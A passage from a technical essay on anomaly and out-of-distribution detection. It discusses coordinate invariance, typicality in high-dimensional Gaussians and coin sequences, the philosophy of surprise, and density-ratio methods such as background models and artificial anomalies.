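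The article supports the objection with a story about scientists who have discovered a new particle. Each particle has a state between 0 and 1. The scientists know that the states are uniformly distributed except in one of n equal intervals, where the density is half as high as elsewhere. They want to find that interval, which is by definition the anomalous region. They have an infinite supply of particles but can only tell which of two particles has the higher state. So they compare each particle with many others and record the fraction that had a lower state.

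That fraction is the particle's percentile, and percentiles are uniformly distributed whichever interval is the thin one. With ten intervals, a thin one from 0.3 to 0.4 covers percentiles 31.6 to 36.8, and a thin one from 0.6 to 0.7 covers percentiles 63.2 to 68.4. A particle at the 35th percentile has a state of 0.365 in the first case, inside the thin interval, and 0.332 in the second, outside it. The scientists' records have the same distribution in both cases, so by Bayes' rule, no number of observations should change their beliefs about where the thin interval is.

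The objection depends on the invariance principle, because the story so far shows only that a bad instrument can hide an answer. Suppose the scientists get a better instrument and can read the states directly. A histogram would now show a dip at the thin interval. But the percentile is a continuous, invertible function of the state, so a method that obeys the principle must flag the same particles with the new instrument as with the old one, which means ignoring the dip.

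appliedAI also puts a limit on how well such a method can do. It measures success by the fraction of the flagged region's length, on the scale of true states, that lies inside the thin interval. Averaged over the n possible positions of that interval, the fraction is at most 2/n. With ten intervals, a method that obeys the principle must therefore do no better than 20% for at least one position, and with a hundred intervals no better than 2%. A method could flag exactly the percentiles from 31.6 to 36.8 and be perfectly right if the thin interval runs from 0.3 to 0.4. It would then be entirely wrong for the other nine positions.

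appliedAI has a second reason for thinking the principle too restrictive, which is that methods that violate it have been successful. This is weaker evidence. Le Lan and Dinh state the principle only for unlimited data and capacity, and a method can work well on the coordinates people happen to use without being right in general. The particle story avoids this reply because the scientists do have unlimited data.

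A defender of the principle could answer that the story relies on knowledge that did not come from the data. The scientists know that the normal states are uniform apart from one dip, and that they are looking for a dip in the density on this particular scale. Le Lan and Dinh would call this prior knowledge, and they recommend stating such knowledge openly. But a defender who gives this answer concedes that the scale is part of the definition of the anomaly, which is a good reason for a method to treat the true states differently from the percentiles.

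### Percentiles fixed in advance

The article's Proposition 3 generalises the story to any method that obeys the principle and learns only from the distribution of normal data. The Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement converts the data so that they are uniform in a cube. The method then receives the same uniform distribution whatever the original data were, so it always flags the same region of the cube, which appliedAI calls O. By the principle, it must flag the region of the original space that we get by mapping O back. The data therefore determine only where the boundaries of O fall in the original coordinates, and the method fixed O before it saw any data.

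For a single number, O is a set of percentiles. A method might always flag the highest and lowest 2.5% of values, which for the waiting times means waits below 0.025 minutes and above 3.69. This rule is reasonable for many purposes and obeys the principle. A rule that flags only the highest 5% also uses percentiles, but it violates the principle because the map from x to −x turns the highest values into the lowest.

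A method that flags fixed percentiles can fail when the data have a different shape. Suppose the normal values are split evenly between the ranges 0 to 1 and 9 to 10, and the remaining 1% of the data is scattered across the gap. A value of 5 looks anomalous, but it is at the 50th percentile, so a method that flags the extremes will miss it. A method that flags percentiles 49.5 to 50.5 would catch it, but on a standard Gaussian that method would flag the values between −0.0125 and 0.0125, which are at the peak of the bell curve.

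### In two or more dimensions, all points or none

With two or more coordinates the situation is worse than Proposition 3 suggests. Neither Le Lan and Dinh nor appliedAI draws the following conclusion, but it follows from the map in the proof of Le Lan and Dinh's Proposition 2, which exchanges two points while leaving the whole distribution unchanged. (The published statement of the proposition mentions only that their densities change places, but the map in the proof exchanges the points themselves.)

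Let P be the distribution of normal data, with a strictly positive density on a convex domain, and let R(P) be the set of points that some rule flags given P. Let a and b be any two points in the interior of the domain.

1. By the invariance principle, if a map f changes the coordinates, the rule must flag the same objects as before. So R(f(P)) = f(R(P)), where f(P) is the distribution of the converted data.
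2. Let f be the map that exchanges a and b and leaves the distribution unchanged, so that f(P) = P.
3. The rule sees only the distribution, and the distribution is the same before and after. So R(f(P)) = R(P).
4. Combining these gives R(P) = f(R(P)). The map f carries the set of flagged points onto itself.
5. So if a is in the set, f(a) = b is in it too, and if b is in the set, so is a.

Since a and b could be any two interior points, the rule must flag every interior point or none. For the two-dimensional standard Gaussian, it must therefore flag both the centre and the point (4, 0) or neither, even though the density at (4, 0) is about 3,000 times lower.

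Step 1 is the strong form of the principle, which requires running the method again. Step 2 needs conditions that Le Lan and Dinh's short statement leaves out. The Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement has to be continuous in both directions, which holds if the conditional probabilities vary continuously, as they do for a Gaussian. If the principle covered only smooth maps, the argument would still apply to a detector when the density is smooth, because the angle of rotation in the proof can also fall to zero smoothly.

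Step 3 excludes any rule that uses something besides the distribution, such as labels, a second dataset or knowledge of what the coordinates mean. It also assumes the rule is deterministic, but by the same reasoning a rule that flags points at random must flag a and b with equal probability. The only way to get a 5% false-alarm rate is then to flag every point with a probability of 5%, which catches only 5% of anomalies. A rule that scores points instead of flagging them must give every interior point the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

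The conclusion holds only in two or more dimensions. In one dimension, the only nontrivial continuous change of coordinates that preserves the distribution swaps each percentile with its mirror image, such as the 10th with the 90th. A rule that flags both extremes equally flags the same set of points after this swap.

Strict positivity also matters. Every invertible map keeps a density of zero at zero, so a rule may flag points where normal data can never occur, such as a recorded position of 0.12 metres for the ball in the slot. A rule may also use the probability of each separate piece of the space that the normal data occupy. In the pixel example, the white pixels form their own piece, with a probability of about 0.1%. A rule that flags any isolated piece with a probability below 1% would obey the principle and flag the white specks that density scoring misses.

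Le Lan and Dinh point out that even the slightest Gaussian noise removes these exceptions, because it makes the density positive everywhere and leaves no zero-density gap between the pieces. They think that images of house numbers and of animals might well not overlap, but they are sceptical of geometric intuitions about such high-dimensional data. Their proofs assume a positive density because deep density models spread some probability over the whole input space.

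The derivation also does not apply to discrete data. If the data are words from a fixed list, an invertible map only renames them, and each word keeps its probability. Le Lan and Dinh answer that the choice is made earlier, when someone decides which inputs count as the same item. For text, this includes deciding how to split it into tokens and which language to use, and different decisions give different probabilities.

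For continuous data with a positive density in two or more dimensions, no useful detector that learns from normal data alone can satisfy the invariance principle. Le Lan and Dinh use the principle to criticise density scoring and typicality tests, but any other useful method based only on the distribution of normal data would also violate it. Their argument therefore shows that this distribution does not by itself determine which points are anomalies, rather than that density is a worse choice than its rivals.

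### Two ways out

One response is to give up the principle and justify a particular set of coordinates. A rule with fixed coordinates can distinguish a from b because it doesn't treat the swapped data as an equally good description. appliedAI favours this response for practical work, where usually only normal data are available. It concludes that feature engineering matters even more in anomaly detection than in other areas of machine learning, and it makes practitioners responsible for matching the representation to the method. The precision of the measuring instrument is one possible basis for choosing the coordinates.

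Shell No5 proposes a partial version, in which a method need only respect the changes of coordinates that the problem is known to allow. For a system of many particles, turning or shifting the whole system changes every coordinate but leaves the physical configuration the same, so a model should give both descriptions the same density. This weaker demand does not lead to the all-or-none result, because the map that exchanges two points distorts the space around them, which no rigid motion does. But the proposal helps only where someone knows the symmetries. Rotating a photograph of a 6 produces a 9, and whether a detector should treat the two alike depends on what the detector is for.

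The other response is to keep the principle and give the detector a second input, which describes either the anomalies or something to compare the normal data with. Exchanging two points leaves the normal distribution unchanged but usually alters the second one, so the detector can detect the change. In the particle story, the scientists might also have reference particles whose states are uniform from 0 to 1. With ten intervals, a tenth of the reference particles would fall in the thin one, which covers only 5.3% of the percentiles. On the percentile scale, they would be twice as crowded there as anywhere else, and the scientists could find the interval using only comparisons.

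Le Lan and Dinh lean towards this response. They regard density ratios, which compare the normal density with that of a second distribution, as more promising because the effect of the coordinates cancels and the assumptions are explicit. They acknowledge that such a method still requires a guess about how the anomalies are distributed. appliedAI agrees that the problem should be defined independently of coordinates, at least for testing a detector. It suggests a mixture in which a small fraction of the data comes from an anomalous distribution and the rest from the normal one. The quantity of interest is then the probability that a given point is anomalous, such as the 27% for clicks at 0.01 minutes.

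There may be too few anomalies to learn such a mixture, or none at all. appliedAI therefore lists the assumptions people usually make: anomalies overlap little with normal data, make up much less than half of the total, and are not too concentrated in space. Under these assumptions the method becomes density scoring again, and the last assumption again depends on the coordinates. Measured in minutes, the software's waits have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the human waits 1, so the anomalies are a hundred times more concentrated than the normal data. On the logarithmic scale, both groups have a standard deviation of 1.28.

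An operator who assumes that anomalies are spread out must therefore specify the scale on which they are spread out. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that anyone can determine which representations suit density methods without prior knowledge, such as how the anomalies are distributed.

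## Typical sets and sequences of coin tosses

Density scoring ranks the densest point as the most normal. When data have many coordinates, the densest point can lie in a region where data almost never fall. Some researchers therefore test for typicality instead of low density.

### The centre of a Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions

A Gaussian with 1,000 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, has its highest density at the centre, where every coordinate is 0. The square of each coordinate averages 1, so the squares of all 1,000 add up to about 1,000, and a sample lies about √1,000 ≈ 31.6 from the centre. This distance varies little, and about 95% of samples lie between 30.2 and 33.0.

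In a 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian, the log-density at a point is a constant minus half the squared distance from the centre. A typical sample has a squared distance of about 1,000, so the log-density at the centre is about 500 nats (units of the natural logarithm) higher, and the density is about 10^217 times as high. Yet samples almost never fall near the centre. The probability that all 1,000 coordinates fall between −1 and 1 is 0.683^1,000, or about 10^(−166).

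This is because the volume of a thin shell around the centre grows as the 999th power of its radius, so a shell of radius 31.6 has about 10^499 times the volume of an equally thin shell of radius 10. The density in the larger shell is lower by a factor of only about 10^195, so the larger shell holds about 10^304 times as much probability.

Density scoring with a 5% false-alarm rate flags points more than about 32.8 from the centre and passes everything closer, including the centre itself. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues suspected that something similar explains why the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers high densities, although it never generates images that look like them.

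### The typical set and the typicality test

The entropy H of a distribution is the average of −log p(x) over its samples. A sequence of N independent points belongs to the typical set if the average of −log p over the sequence is within a small distance ε of H. This average converges to H as N grows, so for long sequences the typical set has a probability close to 1.

A single point with many independent coordinates behaves like a long sequence. For the Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, a point at distance r from the centre is in the typical set if

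½ × |1,000 − r²| ≤ ε.

The left side is 500 at the centre and 0 at a distance of 31.6 from it. With ε = 44, the typical set is the shell between distances 30.2 and 33.0, which holds about 95% of samples.

Nalisnick and colleagues turned this definition into a test for a batch of inputs. They average the trained model's −log p over the batch and measure how far the result is from the model's entropy in either direction. They estimate the entropy by averaging −log p over the training data. To set ε, they repeatedly draw random batches from held-out normal data, compute the same distance for each, and choose a value that 99% of the distances fall below. Like density scoring, the test needs no examples of anomalies, but it also flags batches whose densities are too high.

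With the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and nearly all batches of ten, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The test failed on other pairs of datasets. With a PixelCNN model trained on pictures of clothing, it flagged only about 1% of batches of 25 pictures of letters, a lower rate than for unseen clothing. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs an average log-density closer to the training average than that of unseen faces, so no threshold on the distance from the training average could flag the photographs without also flagging the faces.

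Many detectors have to judge one input at a time. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, by Wang, Dai and colleagues, scored single images by how far their log-density lay from the median for normal data. Compared with density scoring, this raised the AUROC of an autoregressive model trained on CIFAR-10 from 0.16 to 0.69 for house numbers. It lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.77 for celebrity faces, because flagging unusually high densities creates false alarms that density scoring avoids.

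A point can also have exactly the typical log-density and still be plainly abnormal. Suppose the 1,000 coordinates are sensor readings, and a broken sensor repeats the value 1. The squares add up to 1,000, so this input lies in the middle of the typical set. Wang and colleagues give a similar example in which the first two coordinates lie on a circle of radius √2 and every later pair repeats them. Their test predicts each coordinate from the earlier ones and checks whether the errors are correlated, so it would catch the repetition. It achieved an AUROC of 0.83 for house numbers and 0.97 for faces with the same kind of model.

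They also point out that the guarantee behind typicality holds only for special kinds of distribution. It can fail for a mixture in which half the data follow the Gaussian above and half follow one with the same centre and twice the standard deviation. Samples lie about 31.6 or about 63.2 from the centre, and the log-density of the nearer group is about 693 nats higher. The average log-density falls halfway between the two groups, about 347 nats from that of nearly every sample. A point at distance 45, where practically no data fall, has a log-density only about 100 nats from the average, so the test rates it as more typical than almost any real sample.

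### Typicality in other coordinates

The typicality test uses the density, so changing coordinates can also change which points it flags. For the exponential waiting times, the log-density in minutes is −x, with an average of −1. A 0.01-minute wait is 0.99 from that average, and a 3-minute wait is 2.00 from it. On the logarithmic scale, the distances are 3.04 and 0.32. If the operator sets ε on each scale to pass 95% of normal waits, the test flags only the 3-minute wait in minutes and only the 0.01-minute wait on the logarithmic scale.

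The Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement makes the density 1 everywhere, so log p is 0 at every point and the entropy is also 0. As Le Lan and Dinh note, every point and every batch then passes the typicality test, however small ε is.

Fixing the distribution in advance doesn't help, because the map in their Proposition 2 can swap the centre of the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian with a point 31.6 away. The object that was at the centre then passes the typicality test, and the other object fails it.

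### The likeliest sequence of a biased coin

Relabelling discrete outcomes doesn't change their probabilities, so the typicality test gives the same results under any labels. However, the most probable outcome still differs from the typical ones.

Let a coin land heads with probability 0.6. The likeliest sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with a probability of 0.6^100, or about 6.5 × 10^(−23). Dividing its negative base-2 logarithm by 100 gives 0.737 bits per toss. The entropy of the coin is

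−0.6 × log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 × log₂ 0.4 = 0.971 bits per toss.

About 97% of sampled sequences have between 50 and 70 heads, and their negative log-probabilities are between 0.912 and 1.029 bits per toss. All heads is far outside this range, so it is atypical. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads, but there are about 1.4 × 10^28 sequences with 60 heads and only one with 100.

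A rule that flags the least probable sequences would flag those with few heads and pass the all-heads sequence. The typicality test seems better because it flags both extremes, but Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary.

Advocates of typicality argue that the typical set is small and contains nearly all the probability, so a point outside it is suspect. Zhang and colleagues reply that other sets also have these properties. Their example is a coin with 75% heads, but the argument also works with 60%. Replacing one 60-heads sequence in the typical set with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly higher probability. If being outside a small, highly probable set makes a sequence anomalous, then the removed sequence is now an anomaly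 and all heads is normal.

Repeating such exchanges until they bring no further gain leads back to choosing the most probable sequences, which is the discrete version of density scoring. According to Zhang and colleagues, the typical set is distinctive because its members have nearly equal probabilities, a property that anomaly detection does not require.

They also explain the test's successes with images another way. They think the true density of CIFAR-10 photographs is probably zero at an image of a house number, and trained models mistakenly assign a high one. A test that flags unusually high densities would then work because it compensates for the model's error. Wang and colleagues, however, think high-dimensional geometry may explain the failures better than a defect of deep networks. They found that even a plain multivariate Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 gives house numbers higher densities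 than photographs, with an AUROC of 0.02. But a plain Gaussian is also a poor model of photographs, so this result doesn't exclude estimation error.

The coin example offers a partial defence of the typical set. With a 60% coin, the log-probability of a sequence depends only on its number of heads, so the typicality test flags sequences whose number of heads is far from 60. That is a sensible way to check whether someone has switched the coin for one with a different bias. Replacing one arbitrary sequence with 60 heads serves no such purpose. But this defence relies on a guess about what might have gone wrong, which is not part of the typical set's definition.

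### A fair coin

The defence fails completely for a fair coin. Every sequence of 100 tosses has the same probability, 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^(−31), so its negative log-probability is exactly 1 bit per toss, which equals the entropy. Every sequence, including all heads, is therefore exactly typical, and the test cannot flag anything.

If a coin lands heads with probability 0.5001, the log-probability of 100 tosses still depends slightly on the number of heads. All heads then has a log-probability ten standard deviations from the average, so a threshold set on normal data would flag it. At exactly 0.5, every sequence has the same log-probability, so the threshold cannot distinguish all heads from any other sequence. But whether a run of 100 heads counts as an anomaly should not depend on a bias of 0.0001.

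All heads may seem special because we sort sequences by their number of heads. Lange (2008), answering a reader's question on a philosophy website, points out that 20 heads in a row is exactly as likely as any other particular sequence of 20 tosses, but much less likely than getting ten heads and ten tails in some order. The 184,756 sequences with ten heads have a combined probability of 17.6%, while the one sequence with 20 heads has a probability of about one in a million.

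But this doesn't explain why we should count heads. A sequence of 20 tosses that alternates perfectly between heads and tails has ten heads, so it is as ordinary as a sequence can be by this measure, but most people would find it suspicious.

### Surprise and rival hypotheses

The philosopher Paul Horwich gave a more general account in *Probability and Evidence* (1982). He wrote that an improbable event E is surprising only if the supposed circumstances that make it improbable are "themselves substantially diminished in probability by the truth of E" (quoted in Baras 2019, *Why Do Certain States Of Affairs Call Out For Explanation?*). He added that this happens when some initially implausible alternative would make E highly probable.

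Suppose that before the first toss we give a probability of one in a million to the coin having two heads. A two-headed coin is certain to land heads 100 times in a row, whereas a fair coin does so with probability 2^(−100). By Bayes' rule, the odds in favor of a two-headed coin after 100 heads are about 10^24 to 1. They are already about even after 20 heads, because 2^20 is about a million.

Some hypotheses would also make an irregular sequence certain, such as that someone rigged the coin to produce exactly that sequence. But there are 2^100 such hypotheses, one for each possible sequence. If rigging has a prior probability of one in a million, divided equally among all the sequences, then seeing any one sequence leaves the probability of rigging at one in a million. All heads is different because we think a rigged coin is far more likely to produce it than to produce any particular irregular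 sequence.

Harker (2012) argues in *A Surprise for Horwich* that Horwich's account misses important features of surprise. According to Baras, Harker and George Schlesinger both object that if we first established beyond doubt that a die was fair, and it then landed on five ten times in a row, we would be more surprised than ever, although no rival hypothesis would be left. Baras replies that this confuses the feeling of surprise with a reason to look for an explanation, and that someone certain that the die is fair should conclude that the fives were a coincidence.

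Baras objects that the sequence 3535353535 seems to call for an explanation as much as ten fives do, but it is hard to name a plausible hypothesis that predicts it. The hypothesis that a magician likes this pattern would predict it, but a similar hypothesis would predict 1642346124, so the account has to exclude far-fetched hypotheses. Baras argues that if it admits only those with a non-negligible prior probability, Bayes' rule is sufficient by itself, and being "striking" gives no separate reason to look for an explanation.

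This objection matters less for anomaly detection than for philosophy because a detector can use Bayes' rule, but it is hard to say where the prior probabilities should come from. In his later book *Calling for Explanation*, Baras suggests that we suspect a long alternating sequence because experience has taught us that simple patterns often have natural or human causes. Bhogal (2024), reviewing the book, doubts this because he has never seen a long alternating sequence of tosses and thinks that every simple pattern of tosses he has seen arose by chance. He also suspects that the argument is circular, since our earlier judgements about which patterns had causes may have relied on finding some patterns striking.

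A more radical answer is that nothing needs explaining. *Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising* (Smith, 2017) defends this view, starting from the run of heads that opens Tom Stoppard's play *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead*. The view fits someone who knows for certain that the coin is fair, since all sequences are then equally probable and no rival hypothesis is available. But the operator of an anomaly detector never has that certainty, because the operator is trying to find out whether the data still come from the normal source. That requires some idea of what other sources would produce, which the probabilities of a fair coin's sequences don't provide.

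### Grouping outcomes

As with the bins for the waiting times, the probability of a group of sequences depends on how the groups are defined. We can group sequences by their number of heads, or by their number of changes, meaning tosses that differ from the toss before. For each of four sequences of 100 fair tosses, the table gives the probability of the group that contains it.

| Sequence | Probability of the sequence | Group: same number of heads | Group: same number of changes |
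|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 8 × 10^(−31) | 8 × 10^(−31) | 1.6 × 10^(−30) |
| Alternating heads and tails | 8 × 10^(−31) | 0.080 | 1.6 × 10^(−30) |
| 50 heads, then 50 tails | 8 × 10^(−31) | 0.080 | 1.6 × 10^(−28) |
| An irregular sequence with 50 heads and 49 changes | 8 × 10^(−31) | 0.080 | 0.080 |

If we count heads, only the first sequence stands out, but if we count changes from one toss to the next, the first three do. A detector that grouped sequences by their first toss would put each of them in a group with a probability of one half and flag none. We would count heads if we expected biased coins, and changes if we expected a machine that follows a pattern.

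Le Lan and Dinh see such a deliberate choice of groups as a way of stating prior knowledge. Some groupings are less deliberate. For example, text-analysis software may treat "run" and "running" as one word or two, which affects how probable each one is.

Even when no outcomes are merged, the way data is split into pieces can affect a detector that averages over them. Language models, for example, process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a common score for a text is its average log-probability per token. Suppose each block of ten consecutive heads from the 60% coin becomes a single token and every other toss remains its own token. All heads still has a total of 73.7 bits, but over 10 tokens instead of 100, so it averages 7.37 bits per token. A sequence with 60 heads and no run of ten still has 100 tokens and an average of 0.971. All heads, the most probable sequence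 per toss, is now far less probable per token than the ordinary sequence, although neither sequence's total probability has changed.

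## Density as a ratio to a reference measure

The density at a point is the probability of a small region around it divided by the size of that region. Le Lan and Dinh observe that a change of coordinates alters only the size. This suggests dividing instead by the probability that a second distribution gives the region, since no invertible map changes either probability.

### What a density divides by

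A measure assigns a number to each region of a space. Length, area, volume and probability are all measures. The density of a distribution P with respect to a reference measure μ is the limit of P(region) / μ(region) as the region shrinks to a point. This density is also called the Radon–Nikodym derivative, written dP/dμ. It exists as long as every region of size zero under μ also has probability zero.

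About 0.000495 of the exponential waiting times fall between 3 and 3.01 minutes. This interval has a length of 0.01 in minutes and 0.00333 on the logarithmic scale, and dividing the fraction by each length gives densities of about 0.050 and 0.149. We can also get the second density by keeping the times in minutes and assigning each short interval from x to x + h a size of h/x. Changing coordinates before computing a density therefore has the same effect as changing the reference measure.

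For coin tosses, the usual reference measure counts outcomes, so each sequence has size 1 and its density equals its probability.

Stern, Pereira and colleagues compare coordinates to map projections in *The e-value and the Full Bayesian Significance Test* (2022). On a Mercator map, a region at 60 degrees north takes up four times as much paper as an equally large region at the equator. If both regions have the same number of people per square kilometre, the northern one has a quarter as many per square centimetre of map. But the number of people per doctor in each region is the same on every map.

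To weigh evidence about an unknown quantity, Stern and colleagues divide its density given the data by a reference density that represents having no information. This ratio does not depend on the choice of coordinates. If the reference density is constant, the ratio is proportional to the ordinary density, so using a density alone is in effect dividing by a constant.

### Why the coordinates cancel

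Let p_in be the density of the in-distribution and p_out that of the out-distribution. Their ratio at a point x is

r(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x).

A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same Jacobian determinant, so it cancels in their ratio. In the example of software clicks among human ones, the ratio at a wait of 0.01 minutes is 37.2 on either scale.

If a fraction α of all points are anomalies, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a point is anomalous as

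α p_out(x) / (α p_out(x) + (1 − α) p_in(x)) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α) / r(x)).

The right side depends on the densities only through r(x), so this probability is also the same in all coordinates. This is why software's 27% share of the clicks at 0.01 minutes did not depend on the scale.

Kasieczka and colleagues note that the cancellation is exact only for invertible maps, although it may hold approximately for others. They add that a network that learns the ratio from limited data may still learn it better in some coordinates than in others, which is why practitioners standardize their inputs.

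### The best ranking when the out-distribution is known

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, published in 1933, implies that flagging the points with the highest r(x), the ratio of anomaly density to normal density, catches the most anomalies at any given false-alarm rate. Suppose a detector flags a region where r is 2 and passes another where r is 5, and each region holds 0.1% of normal data. The first holds 0.2% of the anomalies and the second 0.5%, so flagging the second instead of the first catches another 0.3% of the anomalies at the same false-alarm rate. An improvement like this is possible unless the detector already flags the points with the highest r.

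Because the density ratio gives the highest detection rate at every false-alarm rate, it also gives the highest AUROC. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) draws this conclusion for OOD benchmarks, where researchers have samples from both distributions. Any score that always rises with r, such as the probability that a point is anomalous, ranks the points in the same order, so it does equally well.

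### Density scoring as a bet on uniform anomalies

If p_out is constant, r(x) is a constant divided by p_in(x), so flagging high ratios is the same as flagging low densities. According to Le Lan and Dinh, Bishop interpreted density scoring this way in 1994. Scott and Blanchard (2009) write in *Novelty detection* that most work on the subject implicitly assumes that novelties are uniformly distributed.

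In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) extend Bishop's result to the AUROC and ask when density scoring can be optimal.

1. The best possible AUROC comes from ranking points by r(x).
2. Density scoring ranks points by p_in(x) alone, with lower values counting as more anomalous. To be optimal, it must produce the same order as r(x).
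3. This requires r(x) = g(p_in(x)) for some decreasing function g.
4. Multiplying both sides by p_in(x) gives p_out(x) = p_in(x) × g(p_in(x)). All points with the same normal density must therefore have the same anomaly density.
5. A constant p_out meets this condition, with g(p) = constant / p.

Density scoring can be optimal even when anomalies are not uniform. Suppose normal waits are exponential with a mean of 1 minute, and anomalous waits are exponential with a mean of 2. The ratio of anomalous to normal density is then 0.5 × e^(x/2), which falls as the normal density rises, so density scoring is optimal. Its AUROC is only 0.67 because the two distributions overlap heavily. If the anomalous waits have a mean of half a minute instead, the ratio is 2e^(−x), so density scoring ranks every pair of waits in the opposite order to the ratio and has an AUROC of 0.33.

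The condition in step 4 is harder to meet with more coordinates. In a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, the points of equal density form circles around the centre, so the condition requires the density of anomalies to be constant around each circle. Anomalies that tend to lie on one side violate it.

A uniform out-distribution also needs limits, because a constant density over an infinite range would integrate to more than 1. If anomalous waits are uniform from 0 to 20 minutes, the ratio for a 25-minute wait is 0, so the optimal rule does not flag it, but density scoring does. The disagreement hardly matters here, because only about two normal waits in a billion last longer than 20 minutes.

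Järve and colleagues conclude that density scoring is not fundamentally flawed, because it is optimal in any space where the anomalies are uniform. They conjecture that a suitable transformation to such a space always exists, but leave the question to future work. When the out-distribution has a positive density, the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement is such a transformation if we apply it to the anomalies instead of the normal data. It makes the anomalies uniform in a cube, where the normal data has density p_in/p_out. Ranking by density in the cube is then the same as ranking by the density ratio, but constructing the transformation requires knowing the out-distribution.

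### What each coordinate assumes about waiting times

If anomalies are uniform in x, the ratio of their density to that of the exponential waits is proportional to 1/e^(−x) = e^x. This is 1.01 at x = 0.01 and 20.1 at x = 3, so the long wait is more anomalous.

If anomalies are uniform in log x, their density in minutes is proportional to 1/x, and the ratio is proportional to e^x/x. This is 101 at x = 0.01 and 6.7 at x = 3, so changing the assumption about anomalies has made the short wait the more anomalous one. Calculating in logarithms gives the same scores, because the normal density is then x × e^(−x) and the anomaly density is constant.

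Choosing a coordinate for density scoring therefore amounts to assuming that anomalies are uniform in that coordinate. The density of such anomalies over minutes is proportional to the slope of the map from minutes to that coordinate, so we can work out the assumption behind each of the four coordinates used earlier.

| Coordinate for density scoring | Implied distribution of anomalies | Score at x = 0.01 | Score at x = 3 |
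|---|---|---|---|
| x | Uniform in minutes | 1.01 | 20.1 |
| log x | Uniform in the logarithm | 101 | 6.7 |
| 1 − e^(−x) | Same as normal waits | 1 | 1 |
| (1 − e^(−2x))/2 | Exponential, with a mean of half a minute | 0.990 | 0.050 |

The scores are proportional to p_out/p_in, so they are comparable only within a row. Density scoring fails on percentiles (third row) because using it there means assuming that anomalies have the same distribution as normal data, and no detector could separate the two. Using it in the fourth coordinate, which reversed the density ranking, means assuming that anomalies are mostly short waits, and under that assumption flagging short waits is correct.

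### Artificial anomalies

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, define anomalies as the points where the density of the data with respect to a reference distribution μ is at most a threshold ρ. They stress that the definition depends on μ as much as on ρ. Many popular methods, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly take μ to be uniform, so the user chooses only ρ.

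They also show that finding these anomalies is a classification problem. One can draw artificial points from μ, mix them with the real data so that real points make up a share 1/(1 + ρ), and train a classifier to tell the two apart. The ideal classifier labels a point as artificial exactly where the density is below ρ. Practitioners were already training classifiers on artificial anomalies as a rule of thumb, and this result justifies the practice if they sample the artificial points correctly.

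For the waiting times, we use equal numbers of real and artificial waits, so ρ = 1, and draw the artificial ones between 0.001 and 20 minutes. If we draw them uniformly in minutes, the ideal classifier flags waits above 2.996 minutes. If we draw them uniformly in the logarithm, it flags waits below about 0.11 minutes or above about 3.56. These cutoffs depend on how we drew the artificial waits, not on the scale in which the classifier receives the data.

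### Background models

For images and text, uniform noise is a poor guess at what anomalies look like. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) instead trains a second model to supply the denominator. The paper addresses a medical problem, in which a classifier that identifies bacteria from DNA fragments will encounter species missing from its training data. A density model trained on known bacteria separated them from unknown ones with an AUROC of only 0.626. Its scores depended heavily on a fragment's share of the letters G and C, which varies from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria and is a poor guide to whether a species is known.

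Ren and colleagues assume that an input consists of a background part, such as the overall share of G and C, and a meaningful part, such as the patterns typical of a species. To build the background model, they replaced letters at random positions in the training data, usually 10% to 20%, and trained the same kind of network on the result. These changes destroy the patterns but keep much of the general statistics. If both models describe the background equally well, it cancels when we divide the ordinary model's density by the background model's, and the ratio is low for anomalies.

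The AUROC for bacteria rose to 0.755. With clothing pictures as normal data and handwritten digits as anomalies, it rose from 0.089 to 0.994, and with CIFAR-10 and SVHN it rose from 0.095 to 0.931. In the clothing experiment, the original log-density had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels in an image, so it mostly measured how empty the picture was.

These results relied on some information about anomalies. Ren and colleagues chose the amount of random change using other outliers: pictures of letters for the clothing experiment, grey versions of the photographs for CIFAR-10, and bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 for the DNA experiment. The test anomalies were different from these, and Ren and colleagues report that simulated outliers can also be used for tuning.

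The theory also doesn't explain why the method worked so well. The ratio is optimal for detecting randomly altered clothing pictures, not handwritten digits. Ren and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish normal pictures from altered ones. With unlimited data, it would rank pictures by nearly the same ratio, but on the digits its AUROC was 0.455, slightly worse than guessing. They suggest that features good for recognising altered pictures may not carry over to real anomalies. The two methods estimate almost the same quantity, so the large gap between their results means that much depends on how the networks behave far from their training data.

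Later researchers raised further problems. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) objects that the method requires a new background model for each type of training data, and that both models must capture the background equally well. *Resultant* (2024) shows when subtracting the background model's log-density widens the average gap between normal data and outliers. The change in the gap is

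(average background log-density of outliers) − (average background log-density of normal data).

By this measure, the correction therefore helps only if the background model gives outliers a higher average log-density than normal data. That is plausible for house numbers, to which density models tend to assign too high a density. If the background model gives outliers a lower average log-density than normal data, the subtraction narrows the gap.

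### Auxiliary outliers

Another way to supply the denominator is to collect real examples of other things. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats each pixel as a separate test between the two distributions. Nobody has a sample of the true out-distribution, which would have to cover every kind of object missing from the training data. The method therefore uses outlier exposure, training a network on an auxiliary dataset of outliers instead. The network estimates the ratio directly, without estimating either density.

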